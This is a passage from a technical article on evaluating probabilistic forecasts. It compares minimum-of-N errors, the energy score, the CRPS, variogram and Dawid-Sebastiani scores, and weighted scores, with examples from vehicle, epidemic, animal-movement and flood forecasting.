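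The method can also expose a poor distribution. When Knoche and colleagues applied it to MTR, a model built for Waymo, minFDE improved from 1.24 to 1.06 metres. For QCNet, a model built for Argoverse 2, minFDE got much worse, rising from 1.34 to 2.96 metres in one version. They attribute this to QCNet aligning each distribution with the car's last recorded heading, which is the wrong direction once the road bends. The model compensates by making the distribution wider and rounder, so the six best points for that distribution are too far apart. Scoring QCNet's direct outputs had not revealed the problem, because the score depended only on where the six paths were.

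These results come from Waymo alone. In early trials on Argoverse 2, the version trained on each time step seemed prone to overfitting. The procedures use only end points, so they don't measure whether the rest of a path is realistic.

### Reporting the first choice and the full set

A benchmark can also keep the six paths and report more than one number about them. *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts six paths and a probability for each, using only what is visible before the prediction starts. The paper reports the error of the most probable path, which is the error a system would get if it had to commit to one. It also reports the average error weighted by the predicted probabilities, the energy score, and a score for the predicted chances of stopping, going straight, turning left and turning right. It uses the minimum error over the six paths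 only to check coverage.

The table compares the same network trained on Argoverse 2 with a winner-takes-all loss, with the energy score, and with the energy score while holding all six probabilities equal. The results are averages over five training runs, measured on nearly 25,000 validation scenes.

| Training | Energy score | Weighted average error | Error of first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 2.22 | 3.11 m | 2.49 m |
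| Energy score | 2.08 | 2.79 m | 2.47 m |
| Energy score, equal probabilities | 2.10 | 2.82 m | 2.74 m |

Training on the energy score unsurprisingly improved that score, by 6.5%, and also improved the weighted average error by 10%. The result for the first choice differed by only 2 cm, which is well within the variation between runs. A planner that uses all six paths with their probabilities would therefore get a better forecast, but a user who needs a single path would notice almost no difference.

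With equal probabilities, the energy score is only about 1% worse, but no path is ranked above the others, so the model's "first choice" is just the first path on the list. The first-choice error was 27 cm larger on average and varied widely between runs. Producing a good set of paths is separate from choosing well among them, and the full-set score alone barely reflects the loss of the ability to choose.

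### When the minimum is a fair score

The best argument for scoring by the minimum error is that a planner may use the whole set of predictions. *Future-Oriented Navigation* (Zhang, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for mobile robots that accounts for several predicted motions of each obstacle when it plans. Such a planner needs the set to include the right path, even if nothing identifies which one it is.

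Ma, Inala and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, describe a junction where 90% of cars turn right and 10% drive straight. A model trained on this data produced no straight path in 100 independent samples. They then trained a sampler to choose paths that were likely under the model but ended far apart, and two samples from it covered both options.

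The model in the original failure must have made driving straight far too unlikely, since an accurate model would miss a 10% option 100 times in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. But even with an accurate model, there is reason to choose samples deliberately when the set is small, because six independent samples leave out the straight path 53% of the time.

So the minimum is a fair score for a planner that receives exactly N paths, checks its plan against each one and gets their probabilities from another source. It is not fair if the planner treats the paths as equally likely. With the two-path set, that planner would assign a 50% probability to a car going straight when the true figure is 10%, and it might brake for the car at every junction.

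The minimum error also doesn't penalize absurd paths, which a cautious planner has to account for. Ma and colleagues note that a sampler trained only for variety may cover every option with unrealistic paths. A separate check can catch some of these. Song and colleagues measured how much of their predicted motion stayed on drivable ground, and 99.3% did, although the check doesn't rule out collisions or driving in the wrong lane.

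Another defence of the minimum is that one wild sample can't ruin it. In the earlier example with end points 1.5, 4 and 9 metres from the truth, moving the last one to 90 metres raises the average error from 4.8 to 31.8 metres but leaves the minimum unchanged. This is an advantage if the wild path is a glitch that later software will reliably remove. If the path reaches the planner, the score should reflect it, as the average does. The minimum is also extremely sensitive to unusually good samples, because one lucky sample sets the score however bad the others are.

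Datasets with several recorded futures address a different complaint, that a whole set of predicted paths is judged by the one future that happened to occur. Ma and colleagues used Forking Paths, which recreates real pedestrian scenes in a driving simulator and has several people steer the same pedestrian from the same starting point. A model that predicts both a left and a right turn can then get credit for both, if different people chose them. This makes the minimum error a much better test of coverage in each scene.

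Recording more futures doesn't correct the spread, however. The expected score already averages over every possible outcome, so more recordings only bring the measured score closer to that average, and the spread that scores best is as wrong as before. The extra futures help only if the evaluator uses them for something other than this score, such as comparing how often people turned left with how often the model predicted they would. Even then, the comparison depends on how realistic the simulator is, since people who steer a figure on a screen may not choose left and right in the same proportions as people on a real street.

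## Proper scoring rules and the energy score

Weather forecasters faced misleading scores long before researchers began sampling pedestrian paths. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that checking forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Squaring the gap removes this incentive, because the expected penalty becomes 0.21 for stating 70%, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. This squared penalty is the Brier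 score. By 1988 it was one of the most widely used scores for rain probabilities, and the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory from McCarthy, who in 1956 characterised every score with this property for a finite list of outcomes, to Gneiting and Raftery, who extended the result to general outcomes in 2007. The 2005 report version of their paper, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, argues that such scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. If developers tune a neural network to an improper score, it ends up with the same distorted forecast that a dishonest forecaster would announce, even though the network has no private opinion to misreport.

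### What propriety requires

A scoring rule S(F, y) takes a forecast distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number, with lower numbers better. (Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign.) It is proper if, whenever the outcome Y follows a distribution G,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F

where E means the average over outcomes. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F is G.

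Propriety alone is a weak requirement. A score that equals 5 for every forecast is proper. So is the squared distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome, although it is the same for the true distribution and for a single point at the true mean.

Two strictly proper scores can rank incorrect forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and two forecasters put it at 0.01% and 5%. The first does better on average under the Brier score because 0.01% is closer to 1%. The second does better on average under the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, because the first forecaster's penalty is very large when the event occurs.

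scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software library, includes a result by Schervish that explains the difference. Imagine users who each take a precaution if the stated probability exceeds their own threshold c. A needless precaution costs such a user c, and a missing one costs 1 − c. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up the losses of a crowd of these users, and the scores differ only in how many users have each threshold. The Brier score spreads the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. The log score crowds them towards the two ends, where the difference between 0.01% and 5% changes what people do.

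### The log score needs a density

For a continuous outcome, the log score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the observed outcome. It is strictly proper and depends only on the density at y. At the junction where 80% of cars turn left, its expected value is 0.50 for an accurate model and 0.69 for the coin-flipping model. A model that always predicts left gets an infinite penalty the first time a car turns right.

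However, many generative models provide samples without a density. The Social GAN network turns random numbers into a path but doesn't compute how probable that path was. An evaluator can't get a density directly from a list of 20 samples either. The recorded path won't exactly match any of them, so treating the list as the model's whole distribution gives that path a probability of zero, and both good and bad models get an infinite penalty.

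Evaluators can smooth the samples by placing a small bell curve around each one, but then they have to choose its width. If a single sample on a line is one metre from the outcome, a width of 10 centimetres gives a log score of 48.6 and a width of one metre gives 1.4, so the score depends more on the evaluator's choice of width than on the model.

Other fields have the same problem. Many Covid-19 forecasts came as intervals, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the log score can't be computed for them because it needs the full distribution. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* argues that the likelihood is usually intractable for simplified models of chaotic systems and hard to estimate from samples, whereas the energy score is strictly proper and needs only samples.

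### Two terms

The energy score extends the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a score for forecasts of a single number that *Proper scoring rules for estimation* credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. For each threshold x, such a forecast implies a probability that the outcome will be at or below x. The CRPS integrates the Brier score of that probability over all thresholds.

Suppose a forecast gives tomorrow's temperature an equal chance of being 10°C or 14°C, and it turns out to be 11°C. For every threshold between 10°C and 14°C, the forecast gives a 50% probability that the temperature will be above it, so the squared error is 0.25 whether it is or not. Outside that range, the forecast correctly gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the error is zero. The total score is 4 × 0.25 = 1 degree.

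The same number comes from a formula that needs only samples:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. In the example, the average distance from a draw to 11°C is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 degrees. Two draws differ by 4 degrees half of the time and otherwise match, so they are 2 degrees apart on average. The score is therefore 2 − 2/2 = 1.

The first term penalises a forecast for being far from the outcome, and the second reduces that penalty according to the forecast's spread. The forecasts below show how the two terms balance for a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ. All of them have the right centre, and the values are in multiples of σ.

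| Forecast's spread (truth = 1) | Average distance to outcome | Half the distance between draws | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 0.66 |

Without the second term, only the average error remains, and the top row scores best, as before. A forecast's expected error is the average of its samples' expected distances to the outcome. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so whatever the true distribution is, a forecast minimizes its expected error by putting every sample at the geometric median, the location with the shortest average distance to the outcomes.

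The weight also has to be exactly one half. In this example, the best-scoring spread would be 0.69 with a weight of 0.4 and 1.60 with a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 1, widening the forecast would always improve the score, without limit.

For vectors, the energy score replaces the difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two points:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

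A path of 12 positions on a map counts as one point with 24 coordinates. If the forecast is a single point, the second term of the energy score is zero, so the score equals the ordinary error.

This example compares three forecasts of a pedestrian's end point and is small enough to do by hand. The true end point is (0, 0), in metres. Where a forecast has two points, each has probability one half.

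| Forecast end points | Minimum error | Average error | Half the distance between draws | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) only | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (1.2, 0) and (0, 3.5) | 1.2 | 2.35 | 0.925 | 1.425 |

In the second row, the two points are 2 metres apart. Two draws pick different points half of the time, so their average distance is 1 metre, and the second term is half of that, 0.5. The minimum error is the same for all three forecasts, but the energy score rewards the second for being uncertain when its first guess was wrong and penalises the third for a guess that was far too wide. If the points are a sample from the forecast distribution rather than the whole forecast, the second term needs a correction for the number of draws.

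An energy score is never negative, because two draws can't be farther apart than the sum of their distances to the outcome. Evaluators can therefore test their code by checking for negative scores. *Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* (Sun, Walters and colleagues, 2022), an early application of the score to vehicles and pedestrians, reports −0.73 for its own model on a pedestrian dataset, which is impossible under the paper's definition of the score.

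### Why the true distribution wins

The proof compares the forecast F with the true distribution G through a quantity called the energy distance. Let X and X′ be draws from F, and Y and Y′ draws from G. The energy distance is

D²(F, G) = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Averaging the energy score over outcomes and rearranging gives

E ES(F, Y) = ½ D²(F, G) + ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

The last term depends only on the true distribution, so no forecast can change it. It reflects how unpredictable the outcome is. The forecast affects only D², and the score is strictly proper if D² is zero when F equals G and positive otherwise.

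In one dimension, ½D² equals the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions. This integral is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. In more dimensions, the distance between two points is proportional to the average distance between their projections onto a line, taken over all directions of the line. D² is therefore proportional to the average of its one-dimensional values over all directions. It is zero only if the projected distributions match in every direction, which implies that the original distributions are identical. This argument requires average distances to be finite, as they are for any realistic forecast of a path.

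The energy score belongs to a larger family, the kernel scores. A kernel k is a measure of similarity between two outcomes that meets a mathematical condition called positive definiteness. Its score is

½ k(y, y) + ½ E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y)

A kernel score, for which lower is better, falls when the samples resemble the outcome and rises when they resemble each other. A particular distance-based kernel gives the energy score. The scoringrules documentation lists the Brier score and the variogram score as other kernel scores.

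Machine-learning researchers call the underlying comparison the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions based on the largest difference in averages for any function in a chosen class. A kernel score is half the squared discrepancy between the forecast and a point at the outcome. This discrepancy can't be negative, so every kernel score is proper. The score is strictly proper if the kernel can distinguish any two distributions. The popular Gaussian kernel can do this but requires a length scale. If the length is far too short, every sample seems unrelated to the outcome, and if it is far too long, all samples seem alike. The energy score has no such setting, which makes it harder to tune a benchmark in one model's favour.

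### Two samples at the junction

With only two possible outcomes, the energy score becomes the Brier score. Let a left turn be 1 and a right turn 0, and let q be the share of the model's samples that go left. Two draws differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the second term is q(1 − q). If the car turns left, the first term is 1 − q and the score is (1 − q) − q(1 − q) = (1 − q)². If it turns right, the score is q − q(1 − q) = q². With a true probability p of a left turn, the expected score is

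p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecast's error and the second is the unavoidable uncertainty. At p = 0.8, the accurate model scores 0.16, the model that always predicts left scores 0.20, and the coin-flipping model scores 0.25. The coin-flipping model, which was the most likely to include the true turn among six samples, now has the worst score.

The left side of that equation is also the expected minimum-of-N score for two samples. The reason lies in a simple identity. For any two errors a and b,

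min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|

The minimum of two errors is their average minus half their absolute difference. The energy score instead subtracts half the distance between the two samples from the average error. At the junction the two scores are equal, because one sample is right and the other wrong exactly when the samples differ.

For continuous outcomes, the distance between two samples usually differs from the difference between their errors. If one sample lies 3 metres to the left of the outcome and the other 3 metres to the right, they are 6 metres apart but their errors are equal, so taking the minimum error does not reward the spread. Scoring two samples by their minimum error is therefore not a general remedy. In the example with a normally distributed outcome, the expected minimum is lowest when the model's spread is only 0.55 times the true spread. That model averages 0.65σ,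 compared with 0.72σ for the accurate model.

### Epidemic curves

Epidemic models produce many simulated curves of infections over time, and evaluators have usually reduced these to prediction intervals for each week. The standard measure, the weighted interval score, adds up the widths of these intervals and penalties for outcomes that fall outside them. It approximates the CRPS at each point in time.

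Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, tested what this loses. They simulated an outbreak in which each infected person initially infects 2.5 others on average, and generated 100 curves of 60 time steps. They made a second set by shuffling the values at each step among the curves. This kept the distribution at each step the same, but made the individual curves jump about in a way no outbreak would. They scored both sets against another curve from the original simulation, and repeated this 200 times.

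| Forecast | Mean weighted interval score | Mean energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 3,521.6 | 749.6 |
| Shuffled curves | 3,521.6 | 829.9 |

The interval score can't distinguish the two because it treats each time step separately, but the energy score can because it takes one distance for the whole curve. If that distance were ADE, which averages the errors over time steps, the energy score would split into a separate score for each step and couldn't distinguish them either. It would still be proper, but no longer strictly proper. Even with a suitable distance, the nonsensical curves score only 11% worse, and Bay and colleagues acknowledge that the energy score is weak at detecting wrong correlations.

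On real forecasts, the two scores mostly agreed. Bay and colleagues used each score to rank six models from the 2023–24 Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, where teams projected weekly US hospital admissions under different assumptions about vaccination and the dominant flu strain. Across scenarios and locations, the two rankings were identical in 49.7% of cases, and their average rank correlation was 0.87, about what swapping two neighbouring models would produce. The ensemble that pooled the models' curves got its best energy scores in the three scenarios that assumed the H1N1 strain would dominate, as it did that season.

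Large states have larger errors, so Bay and colleagues also offer a version that divides the energy score by the total number of admissions observed. This makes states easier to compare, but the score is no longer proper. Suppose a season will bring either 100 or 300 admissions with equal probability. Dividing by the outcome gives errors in the 100-admission season three times the weight, so the forecast with the best expected score assigns that season a probability of 75%. Dividing by a number known in advance, such as the state's population, would keep the score proper. Dividing by observed admissions doesn't change the rankings within one state and season, since every model's score has the same divisor.

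### Animal tracks

Predicting wildlife movement is a clear case where the best method by point error differs from the best by energy score. *MOVEBENCH* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 2.6 million GPS locations of more than 800 animals from 110 species. Models predict where an animal will be in an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. They are compared with two simple baselines. One always predicts that the animal will stay where it is, and the other is a random walk with typical step lengths and turns.

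Predicting that the animal would stay where it was gave the lowest average distance to the true location, but deepSSF, a neural network that takes maps of the surrounding environment as input, had the best energy score. Both results come from later movements of animals that the models had seen in training.

Average error can favour a forecast that is always wrong over a perfect one. Suppose an animal always walks exactly 1 km in an unpredictable direction. The forecast "don't move" is always wrong by 1 km. A perfect forecast spreads its probability evenly around the circle, and its average error is 1.27 km, the average distance between two random points on that circle. The energy score subtracts half the average distance between two samples from the same forecast, which gives the perfect forecast 0.64 km and leaves "don't move" at 1 km. Letting each model submit its best single point would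 not solve the problem, because that point is the centre of the circle and the perfect model could only tie with "don't move".

To keep animals that travel far from dominating the results, Kay and colleagues also divide each study's energy scores by the average distance its animals moved, so predicting no movement scores exactly 1. This divisor also depends on the outcomes, but one movement barely changes a study-wide average, so it does far less harm than dividing each score by its own outcome.

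The learned models were much less impressive on animals they had not seen in training. Most did not consistently beat the random walk, and deepSSF did worse than it, which suggests that the network had learned the habits of particular individuals. The energy score does not favour a spread-out forecast for its own sake, so a forecast with no uncertainty can beat one that spreads its probability over the wrong places. In one study, the forecast "don't move" had the best (lowest) energy score of all six methods at 12 hours, with 10,626 against 12,145 for deepSSF and 23,740 for MoveFormer, a network trained on all the species together.

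## Errors the energy score barely notices, and scores that catch them

The shuffled epidemic curves had an energy score only 11% worse than the realistic ones. Even under a strictly proper score, a bad forecast may do only slightly worse than the true distribution. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, use "discrimination" to mean a score's ability to give clearly different values to forecasts of different quality.

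Discrimination matters because an evaluator sees only the average score over a limited number of outcomes, not the expected score. For a given number of outcomes, how reliably a score ranks two forecasts depends on the size of the gap between their expected scores relative to the noise in that gap. Suppose forecast A has an expected score 0.02 better than forecast B, and the gap between their scores on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 25 outcomes, the average gap has a standard error of 0.04, twice the true gap, so B has the better average about 31% of the time. Over 400 outcomes, this happens only about 2% of the time.

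### A missing correlation

Pinson and Tastu tested the energy score on normal distributions with two components. In their most extreme case, the two components are always equal. A forecaster gets the mean and spread of each component right but treats them as independent. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected values are as follows:

| Forecast | Average distance to outcome | Half the distance between draws | Energy score |
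|---|---|---|---|
| Components always equal (the truth) | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Components independent | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The independent forecast's draws are 0.15 farther from the outcome on average, but they are also farther from each other, so the spread term offsets 0.09 of that increase. The final score is only about 7% worse. A forecast with the right correlation but both means off by just under 0.4 standard deviations would score equally badly. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast has 0.4, the score worsens by less than 2%. Pinson and Tastu worry that forecasters will therefore have little reason to model dependence at all.

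The percentage makes this example look worse than it is. The gap between the scores is small but has almost no noise, and the correct forecast scores better for every outcome within four standard deviations of the centre, which covers more than 9,999 outcomes in 10,000. An evaluator who computes both scores exactly could therefore nearly always identify the better forecast from a single outcome. When the true correlation is weaker, the gap is noisier and the evaluator needs many outcomes.

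### Averaging over time steps

Computing the energy score separately at each time step and averaging the results weakens it further. Shahroudi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of two forecasts, each made of two equally likely paths over two time steps. The example could represent a pedestrian walking along a road 1 metre wide, who in fact stays on the near side. One forecast has one path along each side of the road. The other has two paths that cross the road, one in each direction.

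At each time step, both forecasts give the pedestrian a 50% chance of being on either side, so the averaged energy score is 0.250 for both. The full score, which treats each path as one point with four coordinates, is 0.297 for the forecast in which the pedestrian never crosses and 0.703 for the one in which they always do. This difference would matter a lot to a driver. Averaging over the two map coordinates instead of the time steps hides other errors, and produces a tie at 0.265 in another of the paper's examples.

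The figures 0.297 and 0.703 use a distance built from fourth powers of the coordinate differences. With ordinary straight-line distance, they would be 0.354 and 0.646. Shahroudi and Kull recommend the higher power to make the distance independent of rotation, but only straight-line distance, which uses squares, has that property. The proof that the energy score is proper also relies on straight-line distance, and in three or more dimensions the fourth-power version isn't proper in general.

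The averaged score does have one convenience, which is that it equals the familiar ADE for a model that outputs a single path.

### Scoring the differences between components

The variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill proposed in 2015, targets dependence directly. For an outcome y with components y1, y2 and so on, and a draw X from the forecast F, it is

VS(F, y) = Σi Σj wij ( |yi − yj|^p − E|Xi − Xj|^p )²

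For each pair of components, the score raises the absolute difference to the power p, then takes the squared error between the observed value and the forecast average. The weights wij are usually all 1, and p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. A higher p gives large differences more influence: a difference of 9 becomes 3 when p is 0.5 but 81 when p is 2.

At each of the two time steps, the pedestrian's position across the road is 0 for the near side and 1 for the far side. The true positions are 0 and 0, so the observed difference is 0. In the forecast without crossings, the difference is 0 on both paths, and the variogram score is a perfect 0. In the forecast with crossings, the difference is always 1, which gives a score of 2 because the sum counts each pair twice.

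However, a forecast that gives probability 1 to the pedestrian staying on the far side also scores 0. Adding the same amount to every component leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it doesn't change the score. The score also doesn't depend on direction, so if the pedestrian crosses from left to right, a forecast of a crossing from right to left gets a perfect score.

The variogram score is proper because it scores the forecast mean of each quantity |Xi − Xj|^p by squared error, which is a proper score for a mean. It is not strictly proper, because many different distributions share the same means of these quantities. An evaluator can add a multiple of the variogram score to the energy score to get a strictly proper score that is more sensitive to dependence than the energy score alone, but has to choose the multiple. The components also need comparable units, since subtracting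 a temperature from a wind speed is meaningless.

The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each component and the covariance of each pair:

DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Apart from constants, this is the log score of a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. It responds strongly to wrong correlations but can't distinguish two forecasts that share a mean and covariance, even if one has a single peak and the other has two. It also needs more samples than coordinates, because otherwise the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The 20 samples typical of pedestrian benchmarks are too few for the 24 coordinates of a 12-step path.

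### Why the simulation studies disagree

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, compared the energy score with three variogram scores. They fitted eight forecasting models to each of three sets of daily data: eight exchange rates, eight interest rates and eight commodity indices. Once per quarter of the data, they treated each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes for the next day from it, and scored all eight models on each outcome.

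The error rate below is the share of single outcomes on which a wrong model scored better than the true one, when the true model had changing volatility and correlations. The ratio, averaged over all the experiments, compares the models' average scores with the true model's.

| Score | Error rate | Ratio to the true model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 39–42% | 1.23 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 31–32% | 2.79 |
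| Variogram score, p = 1 | 39–42% | 5.30 |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 50–54% | 78.13 |

Alexander and colleagues favour the variogram score with p = 0.5 because it had the lowest error rate. The p = 2 version has by far the largest ratio but also the highest error rate, because a few enormous scores dominate its average. It sometimes ranked a wrong model first even with 5,000 outcomes. This is good evidence against judging a score by the size of its percentage penalty.

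With only 100 outcomes, the energy score sometimes ranked each of three wrong exchange-rate models above the true one. The variogram scores with p = 0.5 and p = 1 made this mistake only with the model closest to the true one, which differed just in keeping correlations constant. But the design probably favors the variogram score, which can't detect an error in the mean that is the same for every component. Average returns in all three datasets were close to zero, so the competing models are unlikely to have differed much in their means.

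Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 outcomes and 16,384 samples per forecast. They found the same small percentages but reached the opposite conclusion. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast had 0.3, the energy score worsened by 5%, the variogram score with p = 1 by about 25%, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%.

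They then applied the Diebold-Mariano test, whose statistic is the average gap between two forecasts' scores divided by its standard error. A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for a significant difference. With a true correlation of zero, the statistic for the energy score reached about 4 once the forecast's correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The corresponding correlations were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal distributions, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score. By this test, the energy score was nearly as good as the Dawid-Sebastiani score. Since the statistic grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, about 130 outcomes would have been enough to reach 2 at these correlations.

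The test is a better measure than the percentage, because a percentage depends on where a score has its zero, which has nothing to do with how well the score ranks forecasts. For example, switching from metres to centimetres adds a constant to every Dawid-Sebastiani score, which changes all the percentages but none of the rankings. When the two components are always equal, the correct forecast has a variogram score of zero, so any error in the correlation makes the score infinitely worse in percentage terms.

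Ziel and Berk also tested a case that suits the energy score well. A household uses a burst of electricity in exactly one of three hours, perhaps for a morning shower. One of the wrong forecasts gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a burst. The probability is correct for each hour, but 30% of the samples have no burst and 4% have three. With 32 outcomes, the energy score identified all seven wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores could not identify all of them.

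Their own proposal uses a copula, which describes how components vary together after each value is converted to its rank within its own distribution. They compute an energy score on the ranks and multiply it by the average CRPS of the separate components. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this raised the penalty from 5% to 12%. However, in tests with wrong means, spreads and correlations, its average test statistics were about 2 to 5, compared with 3 to 8 for the plain energy score, so the larger penalty came with even more noise. Converting outcomes to ranks also requires their true distributions, which the evaluator must estimate from many outcomes.

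The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ziel and Berk tested the variogram score only with p = 1, and Alexander and colleagues also found that this version had roughly the same error rates as the energy score. Ziel and Berk included forecasts with wrong means, which the variogram score can miss. They also computed the energy score from thousands of samples in two or three dimensions. In the electricity example, the energy score needed far more than 16 samples to work well against most of the wrong forecasts, and about 1,000 against some. The variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32.

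### How many outcomes and samples a score needs

In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues measured power, the probability that a score detects a known error when the test allows 5% false alarms. They created 19 kinds of error and sized each so that the log score would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. The table shows the power of the other scores for five of these errors, at the best number of samples and averaged over the numbers of components tested.

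| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| All spreads too wide | 52% | 62% | 80% | 64% |
| Misses a correlation shared by all components | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Misses correlations within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Contains an extra cluster of outcomes | 9% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

The CRPS here is an average over components, so correlations don't affect it, and its 8% is close to the false-alarm rate. The Dawid-Sebastiani score does best on correlations partly because the test data were normally distributed. No score reliably detected the extra cluster, which is a concern for path prediction because a model might predict a turn that the road doesn't have.

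When the means were wrong, the CRPS and the energy score matched the log score with up to 32 components and at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than components, their power fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes instead of 30. When correlations were missing, the energy score reached 50% power only with 16 components and at least 8,192 samples. The variogram score did about as well and depended less on the number of samples.

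These results are a problem for research on time series, where test sets typically contain few outcomes. For six popular datasets, Marcotte and colleagues report that researchers typically score forecasts on 5 to 57 outcomes, using 100 to 1,000 samples, although the forecasts have 240 to 60,000 components. The electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but evaluations typically use only seven test windows. Path prediction has more outcomes to test on. Song and colleagues scored their driving model on nearly 25,000 scenes, enough to reveal a small average gap, although six paths per scene describe a distribution poorly.

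An experiment with solar power shows how much the results depend on the data. Marcotte and colleagues trained a model on solar plant output, treated the model's distribution as the truth, and introduced three errors. They also calculated how much profit an operator would lose by planning maintenance and sales with each faulty forecast. The forecasts had 9,864 components and 100 samples, and the test again used 30 outcomes.

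| Error | Profit lost | CRPS power | Energy power | Variogram power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values (average about 3) | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

Here the energy score always detected the missing correlations but usually missed the shift, the opposite of its reputation. Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the missing correlations were easy to detect in these data, and that the shift was hard to detect because there were so many components. The energy and variogram scores were worst at finding the most expensive error. An evaluator who reports the energy score should therefore also report the CRPS of each component and a variogram score, and check which one changes.

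### Scoring forecasts of disasters

Some errors matter more because of their consequences. scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules* cites Savage, who argued in 1971 that a score should make forecasters work hardest on whatever the questioner most wants to know. For a river authority, that may be floods. But judging forecasters only on the days when the river flooded rewards the wrong forecaster.

Suppose the river floods on 5% of days, and nothing distinguishes those days in advance. An accurate forecaster says 5% every day, and an alarmist says 100%. If we score only the flood days, the alarmist gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the accurate forecaster gets 0.90, because the days with false alarms are left out. Testing a detector of harmful outputs only on harmful outputs misses false alarms in the same way.

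Counting each flood day ten times, rather than counting only flood days, reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The forecast with the best expected score becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, show that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled to total 1. Dividing the energy score by observed hospital admissions distorted forecasts for the same reason.

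Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. A forecaster who knows the public will remember only the disasters has to choose between giving honest probabilities and looking good afterwards.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the dilemma by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. The ordinary CRPS covers every threshold, while the weighted version can include only those above, say, 50 millimetres of rain. Allen and colleagues show that this is the same as raising every value below 50 to 50, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Dry days still count, so a false alarm on one adds to the score.

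If every flood follows 60 millimetres of rain and all other days have less than 50, the scores in millimetres are:

| Forecast | Flood day | Other day | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a flood | 9.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Never a flood | 10 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always a flood | 0 | 10 | 9.500 |

The accurate forecast now scores best, and constant alarm scores by far the worst. But the accurate forecast is only 5% better than one that ignores floods. It would take about 300 days, including about 15 floods, for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Weighting makes the score proper for the question the authority cares about, but a reliable comparison still requires enough floods.

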